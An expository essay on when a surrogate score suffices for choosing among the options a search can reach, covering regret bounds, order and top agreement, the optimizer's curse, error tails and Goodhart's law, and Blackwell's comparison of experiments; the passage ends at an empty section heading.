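# Decision sufficiency of a surrogate over the options a search can reach

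## What a surrogate must get right for a choice to be right

A surrogate is a score used in place of an option's true value when that value is unknown or hard to measure. Engineers compare designs in a quick simulation instead of building each one, and chemists rank molecules with a statistical model before synthesizing any of them. They choose the option with the highest score but get its true value. A surrogate is decision-sufficient over a set of options if the option it scores highest has the best true value in the set, or falls short of the best by at most a stated amount.

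Suppose an employer with one post to fill advertises it, receives forty applications, gives every applicant the same one-hour test and hires whoever gets the highest mark. An option is a person the employer could hire, and its true value, v(x), is how well that person would do the job over the following years. The surrogate, s(x), is the person's test mark. The search consists of advertising, collecting applications and marking tests. Its reachable set is the forty applicants, the options that this search, with its method and budget, can bring up for comparison. A more gifted person who never saw the advertisement is outside the reachable set, and a better test would not have changed that. The selected option is the applicant with the highest mark. The regret is the true value of the best reachable option minus the true value of the selected one. If the best of the forty would have been worth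 9 to the employer and the selected applicant is worth 7, the regret is 2.

*Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) lists hiring among its applications, along with tuning robot controllers in simulation before trying them on the physical robot.

The claim is that a surrogate used for choosing only has to rank correctly, or put the right option on top, among the options the search can reach. It does not have to match true values everywhere. A test may still pick the right applicant even if it cannot separate the twentieth from the thirtieth and would badly misjudge people who never applied. But ranking correctly and putting the right option on top are different requirements, and a surrogate can meet one of them on a set of options and fail it on a slightly larger or smaller set.

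Here, R is a fixed, finite set of options, b is the truly best option in R, and c is the option the surrogate selects from R. Regret is v(b) − v(c).

### Value accuracy

One standard asks for scores close to the true values. Suppose no score in R is off by more than e, so that |s(x) − v(x)| ≤ e for every x in R. Then regret is at most 2e. The proof splits the regret into three parts:

v(b) − v(c) = [v(b) − s(b)] + [s(b) − s(c)] + [s(c) − v(c)]

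The first bracket is how much the surrogate underrates the best option, which is at most e. The middle bracket is zero or negative because c has the highest score. The last bracket is how much the surrogate overrates the selected option, again at most e. Ma and Zhao (2026) restate this decomposition as a known result in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a study of surrogates in chemistry, materials science and machine learning. No smaller bound holds in general. If one option is worth 10 and another 8, errors of 1 can give both a score of 9, and breaking the tie in favor of the worse option loses 2.

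In practice people rarely know the largest error, only an average such as the mean squared error on a set of test options. An average does not protect the choice as a bound on the largest error does. Ma and Zhao prove this with a construction, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose one of 100 options is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. A surrogate that errs by 2 on every option, up or down, still scores the good option at 8 or more and the others at 2 or less, so the choice is right. A surrogate that is exact on 99 options but scores one worthless option at 20 has the same mean squared error, 400/100 = 4, but it leads to choosing the worthless option, for a regret of 10, the worst possible.

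The same holds for R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a model explains. Ma and Zhao show that R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 when the selected option is the worst in the set, and hugely negative when the selection is perfect. For example, if a surrogate scores two options worth 0 and 1 at ten times their true values, R² is −161, but the better option still scores higher.

Real surrogates can behave like the constructions. *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization with Independent High-Fidelity Certification for Photovoltaic Hosting-Capacity Planning* (2026) compares two surrogates for planning how much solar generation a power grid can take. Their errors on a fixed test set were nearly identical. Each surrogate then guided its own search over the same space of designs, and a detailed simulator re-evaluated the designs it found. The surrogate trained on data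 alone agreed with the simulator 44.4% of the time, while the other agreed 93.4% of the time. The data-only surrogate failed mainly by rejecting feasible designs. Each of the 72 designs from its search was worse than at least one of the 183 from the other search when compared on all the planners' criteria together, by the simulator's results.

Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, looked for the pattern more systematically. They trained surrogates with five methods, using eight random seeds for each, and measured the squared error on high-scoring designs outside the training data. They then used each surrogate to choose a design and checked that design's true score. The surrogates' ranking by accuracy correlated only weakly with their ranking by true score, at 0.23 for designing the shape of a four-legged robot and −0.24 for choosing DNA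 sequences. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.52, when the surrogates were ranked by the overlap between their top k designs and the true top k, averaged over all k. One likely reason these were still far from perfect is that Tan and colleagues computed the overlap on a fixed collection of designs, whereas each search went wherever its own surrogate led it.

### Order agreement

A chooser who takes the highest score uses nothing about the scores except their order. One can double them all or add a million to each, and the same option wins. Tan and colleagues prove the basic fact: if the score is a strictly increasing function of the true value, the two have the same maximizers. Ma and Zhao extend it to a condition that runs in both directions and allows for a tolerance. Let t be a loss the chooser is willing to accept, possibly zero. Their theorem is as follows:

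The selected option is within t of the best in every non-empty subset of R if and only if no option in R scores at least as high as another that is truly better by more than t.

Suppose first that the condition fails. Then R contains options x and y such that x is truly better than y by more than t, but y scores at least as high as x. A search that reaches only x and y will select y, or may select it if the scores tie. Its regret is then v(x) − v(y), which exceeds t, so the surrogate fails on the subset {x, y}.

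Now suppose the surrogate fails on some subset. Then the best option in that subset is better than the selected one by more than t. But the selected option has the highest score in the subset, so it scores at least as high as the best one. These two options form the offending pair, which completes the proof.

With t = 0 the condition is order agreement, which means the surrogate ranks every pair in the set as the true value does. An inversion is a pair that the two rank in opposite orders. By the theorem, the worst regret that any subset of R can produce equals the largest true gap in any inverted pair. Ma and Zhao call the result a clarifying lemma and do not count it among their main contributions, which is fair, since the proof takes four lines. The result is useful because it shows that the surrogate needs to meet no further condition when the subset is unknown.

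A surrogate can rank two options of equal true value in either order without loss. If it gives equal scores to options of unequal value, something else decides between them, perhaps the order of the list or a coin toss. The theorem assumes that such ties are broken in the worst way, which is why it uses "at or above" rather than "above". Without that assumption, a surrogate that gave every option the same score would pass, since it never ranks a worse option strictly higher. A tie does no damage if a known, fixed rule breaks it in favour of the better option, but the right choice then depends partly on that rule.

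One way to rank options correctly is to estimate their values accurately. If no error exceeds e and x is better than y by more than 2e, then s(x) ≥ v(x) − e > v(y) + e ≥ s(y), so the surrogate ranks the pair correctly. It can therefore misrank two options only if their true values differ by at most 2e, which gives the earlier bound again. But a surrogate can also rank options correctly without accurate values, as the scores multiplied by ten show.

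All this assumes that the search only compares scores, but some searches also use their size. For example, simulated annealing sometimes moves from a better option to a worse one, with a probability that falls as the difference in score grows. Doubling all the scores therefore changes how the search moves, even though their order stays the same. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) notes that a correct ordering is not sufficient there for this reason. Gradient ascent, which climbs the slope of the score, similarly depends on scale, and Tan and colleagues had to adapt the outputs of their ranking-trained surrogate before it worked well with that method. In such cases, the size of the scores affects which options the search reaches, but the final pick among those options still depends only on their order.

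### Top agreement

The proof that order agreement is necessary uses subsets of two options. If the surrogate orders a pair wrongly, a search that never has to choose between those two alone may be unaffected. For one fixed set of options, a weaker standard is enough.

An option is near-best if its true value is within t of the best in R, and clearly worse otherwise. Regret on R is at most t, however ties are broken, exactly when the surrogate scores some near-best option strictly higher than every clearly worse one. If it does, no clearly worse option can have the highest score, so the selected option is near-best. If it doesn't, some clearly worse option scores at least as high as every near-best one, so a clearly worse option can be selected. When t = 0, the condition is top agreement, meaning that the option the surrogate scores highest is also truly the best.

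Only some of a surrogate's errors violate the standard. Underrating bad options or misordering them among themselves does no harm, and neither does underrating good options, as long as one of them still scores highest. The choice goes wrong when an overrated option, one scored above options that are truly better, outscores every near-best option in the set. In the hiring example, the employer can accept a test that fails nine of the ten excellent applicants, provided the tenth gets the highest mark.

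Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, come closest to this standard in print. They divide designs into a near-optimal set and the rest, as above, and define a surrogate's error as the probability that it ranks a random near-optimal design below a random worse one. Ranking mistakes within either group do not count. They argue that training for squared error uses model capacity to fit low-value designs whose exact values do not affect the choice.

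The measure of Lyu and colleagues is still an average over pairs, while top agreement depends only on the highest-scoring option. If 10 of 1,000 options are near-best, there are 9,900 pairs of a near-best option and a worse one. A surrogate that scores one bad option above everything else and is otherwise perfect misranks 10 of those pairs, about 0.1%, yet its choice is wrong. A surrogate that gives one near-best option the top score and the other nine the lowest scores misranks 90% of the pairs, yet its choice is right. A low error on this measure is therefore a good sign for a surrogate, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good selection.

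They also use the surrogate's average accuracy to bound the probability that it ranks a worse option above a near-best one. If the two options differ by at least g in true value, the surrogate can reverse their order only if it errs by at least g/2 on one of them. The probability of a reversal is therefore at most 4/g² times the sum of the mean squared errors on the near-best options and on the worse ones. With a mean squared error of 0.01 in each group and a gap of 1, the bound is 8%. With a gap of 0.1 it is 800%, which is uninformative. When good and bad options are close in value, the surrogate has to be very accurate to ensure the right order, although a wrong choice between them also loses less value.

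Many searches pass on a shortlist instead of a single option, which further reduces what the surrogate must get right. In Tan and colleagues' field, the standard procedure is to send the top-scoring designs, for instance the top 128, for real evaluation. Call an option near-best if its true value is within t of the best. If the k top-scoring options go forward and their true values are measured, the final choice will be near-best as long as fewer than k of the options that aren't near-best score at or above the highest-scoring near-best one.

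### Five options

A small example shows how order agreement and top agreement behave as the set changes.

| Option | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 31 |
| C | 7 | 90 |
| D | 1 | 95 |
| E | 10 | 99 |

The scores are on another scale than the true values, and as estimates they are hopeless. The score of D is off by 94.

A search that reaches only A, B and C selects C, the best of them. The surrogate ranks all three in the right order, so it would also choose correctly from any subset of them. If the search also reaches D, the same surrogate selects D, whose true value is 1, instead of C, whose true value is 7. Widening the search has made the result worse, with a regret of 6. If the search reaches E as well, the selection is right again, because E has both the highest score and the highest true value, and overrating D no longer affects the choice.

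On all five options, the surrogate has top agreement but contains three inversions, because it ranks D above each of A, B and C. Those inversions lead to a wrong choice only when E is unavailable. If E drops out, as a job applicant might after taking another offer, the same scores select D. Of the 31 non-empty subsets of the five options, the surrogate's scores give the wrong choice on the 7 that contain D and at least one of A, B and C but not E. The worst loss is 6, the true gap between C and D, as the theorem requires.

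Order agreement carries over to subsets, because every pair in a subset is also in the larger set. It may fail when options are added, because they create new pairs. Top agreement may not carry over to either subsets or larger sets. It held on A to C, failed when D was added, and held again when E was added, so it held on all five options but failed on the subset A to D. A surrogate that picked well in a small trial may therefore fail when the search reaches more options, and picking well from a large pool does not guarantee picking well from part of it.

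What a surrogate must get right therefore depends on how precisely the reachable set is known. If the chooser will compare exactly these five options, the surrogate needs only top agreement on those five. If the search may stop early or options may become unavailable, the surrogate must rank a good option first in every set that could result. If any subset could result, the surrogate needs order agreement, up to the loss the chooser accepts.

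More accurate scores can tighten the bound on regret without improving any decision. Changing the table's five scores to 2, 3.9, 4, 4.1 and 10 keeps their order, so the inversions and every selection stay the same. But no score is now off by more than 3.1, so the bound from value accuracy falls from 188 to 6.2, just above the true worst-case regret of 6.

### Order is easier to learn than value

A much cruder surrogate is often enough for a chooser who needs only the order of the options. This is the basis of ordinal optimization, a branch of simulation research. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, credit it to Ho and colleagues, who made the point in 1992 about systems such as queues and communication networks. The surrogate there is the average result of n noisy simulation runs of each design. The error of this average shrinks only in proportion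 to 1/√n, but the probability of selecting the wrong design shrinks exponentially in n, as long as extreme results are rare enough.

With more runs, the chance of ranking two designs wrongly can fall much faster than the error in their estimated values. If two designs differ by 1 in true value and a single run of either has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5, then after 100 runs of each, the typical error of an average is 0.5 and the chance of a wrong ranking is about 8%. After 400 runs of each, the typical error has halved to 0.25, and the chance of a wrong ranking has dropped to about 0.2%. The textbook chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* compares this to holding a box in each hand, when almost anyone can tell which is heavier but hardly anyone can tell by how much.

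The same chapter proposes a spreadsheet experiment that takes 200 designs with true costs of 1 to 200, adds a random error between 0 and 100 to each cost, and sorts the designs by the result. On average, about five of the twelve best designs remain among the twelve that look best, although the error can be as large as half the range of costs. Picking twelve at random would catch fewer than one on average.

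Ordinal optimization also relaxes the goal. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, point out that under heavy noise the design that looks best is seldom the best, but the chance that at least one of the apparent top 50 belongs to the true top 50 can be close to one. Their "good enough" set resembles the near-best options above, but they define it by rank, as the top few per cent of designs, whatever their values. They concede that in a space of ten billion designs the top 1% still reaches a hundred million places down from the best. Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2021), in *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem*, show that the probability of success in this sense stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores or of the true values. Regret, however, depends on the true values, so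 widening the gap between the best option and the second best increases the regret of the same wrong choice.

The advantage of estimating order rather than value has limits. Glynn and Juneja prove that if the results of a run have no upper limit and nothing further is known about their distribution, no procedure with a finite expected number of runs can guarantee a small chance of error on every problem. The exponential rate exists, but one cannot safely estimate it from the data. A more serious limit for most surrogates is that their errors are not independent from run to run, so averaging does not remove them. A simulator that leaves out friction, for example, overrates the same designs every time, and running it ten thousand times only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

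## How a stronger search widens the set of options that matter

If a simulator overrates certain designs, the error does no harm until a search finds one of them. Whether the search finds one depends on how it generates designs and how many it can test.

### Method and budget

Random sampling draws options from some source and scores each one. It mostly finds common kinds of option, and with N draws it will probably miss any kind much rarer than one in N. Local improvement starts from one option, tries small changes and keeps those that raise the score. It can reach options that a sampler would almost never draw, but only along a path of rising scores, so the options it can reach depend on the surrogate as well as the budget. Direct optimization works backwards from the surrogate to construct an option with as high a score as possible, for example by following the slope of the surrogate's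 formula. It can find high-scoring options even if they are rare.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied both sampling and direct optimization to a reward model, a program trained to score text as human readers would. They sampled 16,000 short texts from a language model, then ran an optimizer that swapped pieces of text for others that raised the score. The language model would produce the optimizer's highest-scoring text about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, so no feasible number of samples would include it. If the reward model misjudges such texts, the error may determine which text the optimizer selects, but it won't affect a choice among sampled texts.

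A search also widens when someone relaxes a rule about what counts as an option. Sävje (2015) studies an example from experimental design in *The performance and efficiency of Threshold Blocking*. Researchers often sort people into small groups by similarity, then assign treatments within each group. With two treatments, they can require pairs or allow any group of two or more. Every division into pairs also satisfies the looser rule, so if researchers could compare groupings by the precision of their final estimate, the looser rule would never give a worse result. But they don't know that precision in advance, so they compare groupings by how similar the people in each group are. A group of three similar people can score well on this measure, but three people can't be divided evenly between two treatments, and the imbalance adds an error that the measure leaves out. Sävje shows that the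 looser rule can therefore do worse, though it performs relatively better as the recorded characteristics become better predictors of the outcome.

In any search, extra options can hurt a chooser who sees only scores, as option D did in the five-option table, but not one who sees true values.

### Rare overrated options

Suppose a fraction p of the options a sampler can draw are so overrated that they outscore every good one. N independent draws all miss these options with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

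If p is one in a million, this chance is about 0.01% for 100 draws, 1% for 10,000 and 63% for a million. While Np is well below 1, the chance is close to Np, so ten times as many draws make it about ten times as large. A test on 1,000 random options would find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. A surrogate that passed this test would almost certainly be safe in a search over 100 options, but it would probably fail in a search over a million.

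Ma and Zhao prove that 1 − (1 − p)^N is also an upper limit on the chance of selecting an option that the surrogate overrates by more than some tolerance. The chance reaches that limit only if the overrated options also get the top scores. A surrogate may overrate a quarter of all options yet never select one, if those options are mediocre and still score below the good ones. The failure rates Ma and Zhao measured range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

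As the number of draws N grows, the choice depends on a smaller fraction of the surrogate's scores, those at the top. The highest-scoring of N draws lies below a given percentile only if all N draws do, so the chance that it comes from outside the top 1% is 0.99^N, or 53% at N = 64. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that if two surrogates behave alike except in the top fraction d of their scores, the expected true values of their selections differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N times the range of true values. A defect confined to the top millionth of scores hardly affects a search of width 100 but can greatly affect a search of width one million. A wider sampling search therefore needs a surrogate that is right about its most extreme scores, where the designer usually has the least data.

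### More comparisons, and different ones

N options form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and order agreement requires the surrogate to rank every pair correctly. Top agreement requires only the N − 1 comparisons between the best option and each of the others to be correct. These counts are 4,950 and 99 for 100 options, and about 50 million and 9,999 for 10,000 options.

The N − 1 comparisons also change as the search widens. When a sampler goes from 100 draws to 10,000, there is a 99% chance that the best option is a new one. If it is, all 9,999 comparisons that matter are new, and a record of correct choices at 100 draws covers none of them.

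A low rate of inversions among random pairs can be misleading for the same reason. If the surrogate inverts one random pair in a million, 100 options contain 0.005 inversions on average and 10,000 contain 50. Most of those won't involve the best option, but Ma and Zhao show how bad the worst case is. Suppose a surrogate's only mistake is to rank the second-best kind of option above the best kind, and each kind makes up 0.1% of all options. About two random pairs in a million contain one of each. But a search chooses wrongly whenever its options include both kinds, which happens 40% of the time with 1,000 options and 90% of the time with 3,000. In general, the chance that a search over N options chooses wrongly can exceed the inversion rate by a factor on the order of N². The factor is only on the order of N if the tester instead measures how often a random option is truly better than the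 winner of a separate search.

### Value missed and value wasted

The regret compares the selected option, c, with the best reachable one, b. It leaves out what the search never reached. If w is the best option of all, the total shortfall is

v(w) − v(c) = [v(w) − v(b)] + [v(b) − v(c)]

The first bracket is the value missed by not searching further, and the second is the regret. Widening a search while keeping its earlier options never increases the missed value, but it can raise or lower the regret. Leaving aside the resources it uses, a wider search improves the result when the missed value falls by more than the regret rises.

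Suppose there are a million options whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. If a search reaches N of these options, the best one it reaches is worth m on average, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages √2 × m. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so an option's expected true value is half its score. The option with the highest score is therefore worth m/√2 on average, or about 71% of the best reachable option's value, and the regret is the remaining 29%.

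| Options searched | Best reachable | Selected | Value missed | Regret | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 0.73 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 2.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

Expanding the search from 100 options to 10,000 raises the expected value of the selected option from 1.77 to 2.72, but it also raises the regret from 0.73 to 1.13. Once the search has covered every option, the whole shortfall is regret, and only a better surrogate can reduce it. With a perfect surrogate, searching the first 100 options would give an expected value of 2.51, nearly as high as searching all 10,000 with the noisy one.

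In this example, the chance of top agreement, where the selected option is exactly the best one, falls toward zero as N grows, even though the choices improve. Someone who judged the surrogate only by how often it finds the best option would wrongly conclude that wider searches were failing.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall in a similar way for training machine learning models, where the options are models and the surrogate is performance on limited data. It distinguishes approximation error, which arises because no available model is ideal; estimation error, which arises because the data differ from the real world; and optimization error, which arises because training stops short of the model with the best score. Optimization error can be negative, contrary to the paper's claim that none of the three can. Training that stops early can end on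 a model that is truly better than the one with the best score, which is why people often stop it early on purpose.

### The optimizer's curse

In the normal example, the highest of 100 scores averages 3.55, twice the average true value of the option that earned it. The errors average zero over all options but are positive on average for selected ones, because a positive error makes an option more likely to be selected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and warned decision analysts that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when the estimates are unbiased.

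Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line:

s(c) − v(c) ≥ s(c) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c scores at least as high as b. The true values alone determine which option is b, so b's error averages zero. So the expected disappointment, on the left, is at least zero.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has options of equal true value, estimated with independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often without a lucky error. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the best is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler,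 2007) gives this figure in place of the original article's 0.22, which came from a simulation error. Differences between the options therefore reduce the disappointment less than the original article reported.

Errors that all options share also weaken it. Two plans for developing an oil field may use the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, both scores rise and neither plan gains an advantage.

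Disappointment is different from regret. When all options have the same true value, regret is zero whichever one is chosen, yet disappointment is at its largest. By the three-part split used earlier for value accuracy, regret is at most the underrating of b plus the overrating of c. If errors average zero, the underrating of b averages zero, so expected regret is never more than expected disappointment.

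Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate of the option's value. In the normal example, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the order, so the choice and the regret stay the same. The correction can change the choice only when it treats options differently, for instance because some scores are less reliable than others. Ben-Haim objects that the chooser needs a source for the prior distributions.

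Ma and Zhao bound the curse for errors that average zero and have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or rarer. The surrogate then overrates the selected option by at most σ√(2 ln(N + 1)) on average. To see why, let M be the largest of the N errors, or zero if they are all negative. For any positive number k, e^(kM) is at most the sum of e^(k × error) over the N errors and the added zero, and each term averages at most e^(k²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that M averages at most ln(N + 1)/k + kσ²/2, and choosing k to minimize this expression gives the bound.

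For 100 options the bound is 3.04σ, and for 10,000 it is 4.29σ. With normal errors and equal true values, the actual figures are 2.51σ and 3.85σ, so the bound is fairly tight. It grows slowly, with the square root of ln N, so squaring the number of options raises it by only about 41%. The bound holds however the errors depend on one another, but it overstates the disappointment when they are strongly correlated. For example, ten thousand near-copies of a few designs produce about as much disappointment as those few designs alone.

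### Light and heavy tails of error

The disappointment can keep growing while the selected option keeps improving, as in the normal example. Gui and colleagues show that if options with higher scores are truly better on average across the whole range of scores, drawing more options never lowers the expected value of the selection. A wider search can therefore lower that expected value only if the average true value falls somewhere as the score rises.

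When errors are independent of true values, whether this happens depends on the tail of the error distribution. A tail is light if extreme errors become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls, and heavy if they become rare more slowly. Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. If an option scores s, the odds that it is worth 1 are the probability density of the error at s − 1 divided by the density at s.

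| Distribution of error | Odds at a score of 5 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 | over 10⁴³ to 1 |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides), scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is so much more common than an error of 10 that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good option. But if errors follow a power law, the two are almost equally common, so an extreme score gives almost no evidence about whether the option is good.

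Gui and colleagues prove the general result for true values with an upper limit. As N grows, the expected true value of the selected option rises to that limit under normal errors and levels off below it under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of a random pick, even if it first rose well above that average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found the last two patterns for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when further selection does harm.

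If true values have no upper limit, their tail matters too. Kwa and colleagues prove that as selection gets stronger, its benefit shrinks to zero if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, and grows without limit if the errors have a light enough tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when errors and true values both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, the scores track true value very well among the top-scoring options, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extremely good option.

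Scores can correlate strongly with true values overall even when the highest-scoring option is much worse than the best one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts toward whatever the system has already shown. Their surrogate for the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, scores and true values had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a true value of about 56,500, but the highest-scoring setting had a true value of 986.

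### Errors that depend on true value

Light tails protect the chooser only if the errors are no more spread out among bad options than among good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study answers that are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The mean therefore matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at about

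n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. The surrogate scores the right answer higher in 73% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, the crossover comes at about 7. The formula gives only a rough estimate because it ignores how common right answers are, but it shows that a small difference in spread can greatly change the safe width.

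Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true values on a continuous scale. If errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on an option's true value, a search that keeps widening ends up selecting options at the true value where the spread is largest. When that value is below average, the search does worse than a random pick. In one of their simulated failures, the surrogate still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

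*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines errors that correlate with true values. If both are normal with mean zero, the expected true value of options scoring above a high threshold is about the threshold times (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. With equal variances and no covariance, this ratio is one half, as in the normal example. Whenever true values vary more than errors, the ratio is positive and stricter selection keeps raising the expected true value. If errors vary more and tend to be largest for bad options, the ratio can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so stricter selection lowers the expected true value from the start.

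Dependence can be even worse when the errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct power-law errors that tend to be larger when the true value is lower, and selection then drives the true value down to its minimum. In their example, the true value falls faster when the power-law tails are lighter, so heavier tails are not always more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case in which the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit because worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The errors have the same mean and variance at every true value, so a test that measured only those would not reveal the problem.

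### Finding the turning point

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimization, because developers cannot know in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. They think a harmful turning point is likely by default, since only narrow conditions rule one out. The results on tails support part of this argument. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 options, errors with very heavy tails produced a clear decline. Errors from a heavy-tailed distribution close to the normal one produced a steady rise over the whole range, although the theory guarantees an eventual fall, so a rising curve cannot show that a wider search is safe.

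A chooser who can measure some true values can look for the turning point directly within the range tested. Gui and colleagues did this with real answers from language models, using half of the data to set a cap on N and the other half to check it. They found few declines, but most of their tests used only 32 answers per question, which is little evidence about searches over thousands. They advise never extending a rising curve beyond the number of options tested.

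## Blackwell sufficiency and the value of information for a limited set of options

Someone who always picks the option with the highest score treats the scores as true values, but one can also treat them as evidence. An employer who knows that the one-hour test favors fast readers can allow for that, and may rightly hire someone who did not get the highest mark. For someone who uses scores this way, they summarize everything the tests revealed, and the summary is good enough if nothing it omits would have changed the choice.

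The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general theory of such comparisons around 1950. In this theory, the true value of option x, written v(x, θ), depends on an unknown state of the world, θ. An experiment is anything, such as a laboratory test, a survey or a set of marked papers, that produces outcome z with probability P(z | θ) in state θ. A decision problem consists of a set of options, their values in each state and the prior probabilities of the states. The chooser sees the outcome and then picks an option. The experiment's value in that problem is the expected true value of the option picked when the chooser uses the best rule for going from outcomes to options.

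### Blackwell's theorem

One experiment is a garbling of another if adding noise to the other's outcomes, without knowing the state, can reproduce it. Suppose an examiner marks the tests and a clerk copies the marks into a list, getting one in ten wrong at random. The list is then a garbling of the examiner's marks. In symbols, Q is a garbling of P if there are probabilities M(t | z), the same in every state, such that

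Q(t | θ) = Σ M(t | z) P(z | θ), summing over all outcomes z.

Blackwell's theorem is as follows:

P earns at least as much as Q in every decision problem if and only if Q is a garbling of P.

The easy direction of Blackwell's theorem is that if Q is a garbling of P, then P is at least as valuable as Q in every decision problem. To prove this, take any decision problem and any rule for choosing an option after seeing Q's outcome. Someone who has seen only z, the outcome of P, can draw t at random with probabilities M(t | z) and apply the rule to t. In every state, t has the same distribution as it would under Q, so the rule picks each option with the same probability and gives the same expected value. The best rule for P does at least as well.

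The other direction took longer to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves it using a game. One player invents a decision problem and a rule for using Q, and the other picks a garbling of P to feed into the same rule. If P is at least as good as Q in every problem, then for each choice the first player makes, the second has a garbling that does at least as well as Q. A standard theorem about such games then implies that a single garbling works against every problem. That garbling must match Q exactly, because if it made some outcome more likely than Q does in some state,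 the first player could invent a problem that penalizes only that outcome in that state.

A summary computed from evidence is a garbling of it, so the best expected payoff with the summary is never higher than with the evidence. The summary is sufficient in Blackwell's sense if the evidence is also a garbling of the summary. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times and reports only that it came up heads 60 times, a listener can shuffle 60 heads and 40 tails into a random order. The shuffled sequence has the same probabilities as the real one, so the count loses nothing for any decision that depends on the coin's bias. The posterior, meaning the probabilities of the states given the evidence, is always sufficient.

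### Why one search needs less

Blackwell's condition covers every set of options, whatever their values, but a search compares only the options it can reach. Most pairs of experiments cannot be ranked in Blackwell's order, because each is better than the other for some problem. In *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection*, Torgersen repeats the statistician Erich Lehmann's warning that the comparison can depend on problems that don't matter in the case at hand.

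Statisticians have therefore looked at narrower classes of problems. Blackwell introduced comparisons limited to problems with at most k options. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) describes how these comparisons depend on k. As k grows, the condition becomes stricter or stays the same. Once k reaches the number of possible outcomes of the weaker experiment, the condition is the same as Blackwell's full condition, because a rule that picks one option for each outcome cannot use more options than there are outcomes. If there are only two possible states, problems with two options are enough to determine whether the full condition holds.

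Lehmann instead considered only decision problems in which states and options have a natural order and higher options become more valuable in higher states, as taller flood walls do when rivers rise further. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) points out that more pairs of experiments are comparable over this smaller class of problems.

A summary can also be approximately sufficient. Suppose the prior is fixed and true values lie between 0 and 1. A summary then loses at most ε in every decision problem exactly when some garbling of it reproduces the evidence to within ε on average over the states, where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a short proof of this result, which goes back to Lucien Le Cam. The condition still covers every decision problem, including those the chooser will never face.

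### Sufficiency for a given set of options

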